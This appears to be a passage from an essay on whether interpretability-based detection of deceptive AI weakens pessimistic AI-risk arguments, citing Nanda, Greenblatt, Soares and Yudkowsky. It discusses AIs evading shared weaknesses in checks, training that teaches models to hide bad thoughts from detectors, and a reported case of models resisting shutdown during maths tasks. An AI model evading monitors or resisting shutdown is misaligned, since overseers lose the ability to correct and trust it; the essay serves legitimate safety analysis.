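Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that he no longer expects interpretability to make people confident that an AI isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't expect any other kind of safety research to do so either. He used to think interpretability had a low chance of helping enormously, and now thinks it has a high chance of helping moderately. He still thinks that detecting deceptive AI with medium reliability would be extremely useful.

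Nanda recommends using several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses, an approach often called the Swiss cheese model. Suppose a developer runs five checks, each as good as the audit described above, and their errors are independent. If a model passes all five, a 30% estimate that it is misaligned falls to about 0.6%, and a 99% estimate falls to about 57%. But the five checks together would also wrongly flag about 23% of aligned models.

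The result is much worse if the checks all miss the same models. Suppose that one misaligned model in five can evade every check, and each check catches 75% of the others, so the average hit rate is still 60%. Five clean results then lower the 30% estimate only to about 10% and the 99% estimate to about 96%. A pessimist would expect a clever AI to look for such shared weaknesses. Nanda's approach is therefore most convincing for AIs that are dangerous but not yet clever enough to evade every check.

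### What an alarm can still do

For someone who starts at 99%, an alarm raises the estimate only to 99.9%. The alarm may still be worth a lot to that person, because it can change what people do about the risk. For example, it could persuade colleagues who started at 30%, since their estimate should rise to 84%.

In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince decision-makers. Suppose a detector indicates that an AI's proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is probably deliberate, but no human can see why the action would be harmful, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that a company would do anything expensive in response, even if the detector had strong theoretical and experimental support.

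Detection is a weaker safeguard than its hit rate suggests if the company doesn't act on every alarm. Suppose an audit catches 60% of misaligned models, but the company acts on only half of those alarms. Then it stops only 30% of the misaligned models. Deciding before the audit what the company will do if the alarm sounds would help more than improving the detector. Greenblatt suggests that alarms could trigger such commitments, perhaps through a legally binding contract that works as a bet between people who are more and less worried.

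He also thinks an alarm could lead to more convincing evidence. Auditors could use it to search for an input that makes the AI do something plainly bad. They would have to show that they hadn't searched too hard, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned. Readings of a model's internals could also persuade people if they accurately predicted its bad behaviour.

Even if nobody else is convinced, the people who trust the alarm can act on it. Engineers could restrict what the AI can do and check its work more carefully. If the detector is robust enough, researchers could try different ways of removing the misalignment and see which ones silence the alarm. Even someone already 99% sure that the model was misaligned would benefit from being able to compare repairs this way.

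An investigation can also show that an alarming model is harmless. Nanda told Wiblin about models that resisted being shut down while working on maths problems, even when researchers asked them to allow it. His team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its task or guess what its user wanted. When the team told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance disappeared. Nanda wants safety teams to tell decision-makers when a frightening result is not serious, so that decision-makers will believe their warnings about serious ones.

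### If detection worked but nobody could repair the model

Suppose researchers overcome these problems and can detect almost every misaligned AI. The opacity premise would then be false, but many pessimists would not change their minds. MIRI considers the prospects for making superintelligent AI robustly safe "grim" even with effective interpretability tools. Their argument would have to rest on other premises: that nobody could fix the misalignment that researchers detected, that competitors would go ahead anyway, or that people would get only one chance.

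Finding a dangerous goal does not show how to remove it. MIRI argues that an AI has no separate circuits for "badness" that developers could monitor or change, because the same machinery makes it dangerous and useful. Behaviour that looks like power-seeking in one setting might look like commendable effort in another.

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares describes two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals would not in fact benefit from deceiving people, or ensure that it never combines its ordinary skills in ways that lead to deception. He thinks the second would require a deep understanding of the AI's patterns of thought and how it recombines them, which is much more than an alarm provides.

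However, examining a model's internals can sometimes lead developers to a cause they can fix. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, Anthropic traced the fault to badly translated training data. Yudkowsky's claim is much more plausible for a goal that emerged from training as a whole and has no single cause. Nobody knows which kind of fault a dangerous goal would be, so the lack of a known repair today is weaker evidence for pessimism than a reason to think no repair is possible would be.

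Developers might also try retraining the model until the detector stops flagging it. Yudkowsky expects this to produce some better thoughts and some that are better hidden. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model. The detector recognises a bad goal in 900 of them and misses a bad goal in another 90. Only 10 have good goals. If the developer discards the 900 flagged versions, 10 of the remaining 100 are good. The share of good versions has risen from 1% to 10%, but the detector can't help the developer find them, because it flags none of the 100.

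The same method works much better when more of the versions are good to begin with. If 700 versions are good, 270 are detectably bad and 30 are bad in ways the detector misses, then discarding the ones that set off the alarm leaves 730, of which only about 4% are bad. As with the audit, the result depends mostly on the starting estimate.

Training against a detector can be worse than using it to choose among finished models, because training can create hidden bad thoughts that none of the earlier versions had. In experiments, training against a detector has sometimes made a model more honest and sometimes taught it to evade the detector. Redwood Research, replying to a reader, accepted that repeatedly changing a model to pass a detector could make the detector much less reliable, but suggested that some techniques might be robust enough.

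A developer could also keep one detector out of training and use it only for the final check. This would help as long as the hidden thoughts didn't evade both detectors. The developer would have to resist going back to training whenever a model failed the final check, since enough rounds would select for models that passed that check too.

### If competitors went ahead anyway

Yudkowsky's other reason for discounting detection is competition. If DeepMind found that its AI was planning to kill people and refused to run it, he expects that Facebook AI Research would destroy the world two years later. In his view, detection would only mean that people died "with more dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that he had already announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy in a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

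Yudkowsky assumes that within two years of the first developer, five others could also build an AI capable of destroying the world. One developer's good detector could not then protect everyone, because the other five would also have to stop after their own alarms. If each had an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all five would stop is about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%.

This argument is about companies and governments, and it would apply even if every AI were transparent. But detection could affect what they do. Developers might be more willing to stop if outsiders could check everyone's models and a dangerous result convinced every developer. Their alarms would probably not be independent, because one widely believed result might stop several developers at once. Greenblatt's doubts about persuading decision-makers matter more here, since the evidence would have to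 convince rivals who had reasons to reject it.

### If people had only one chance

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Testing weaker AIs would help only partly. He guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after AIs had begun deceiving their developers.

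A working detector would weaken the pessimist's argument. If it detected a problem before people gave the AI a chance to act, they could study the problem and try again. It could also reveal problems that a deceptive AI was hiding. The pessimist would also have to argue that the detector would fail just when the AI became dangerous.

Soares gives a reason to expect this in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), where he imagines someone scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scans work well on mammals, and the observer learns to read what an animal is seeing from its visual cortex. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the old tools can't interpret its thoughts about topology. Soares expects a similar jump in AI, which he calls the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities rapidly extend to many new areas but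 its alignment does not.

A detector could perhaps keep up by becoming more intelligent. But Soares argues that developers would then have to make sure it reported honestly, which is much the same problem they had with the first AI.

Soares thinks interpretability would solve the hardest problems only if the tools could still read difficult concepts after the jump, the AI's design made it easy for people to direct it at a goal they chose, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do so. The first condition concerns opacity, but the other two concern control, so even a perfect detector would leave much of his pessimism in place. He still strongly supports interpretability research and thinks better tools would help even if they fell short of this standard.

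Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, disputes the idea that people will get only one chance to learn. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he accepted that there is some risk when AIs first become powerful enough to take over. But he expects people to see problems coming, and thinks they can already make repeated attempts at overseeing superhuman systems and at interpretability. Wiblin objected that success in aligning current models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

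Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly AI improves. If abilities grow gradually, developers can test the detector on each new model and slow down when its hit rate begins to fall. A drop from 95% to 85% and then to 70% over three generations would be a clear warning, although these rates would be measured on implanted goals, which might be easier to detect than real ones. If the hit rate instead fell from 95% to zero between one model and the next, the detector's success on earlier models would lead developers to trust a clean result even though the detector no longer worked.
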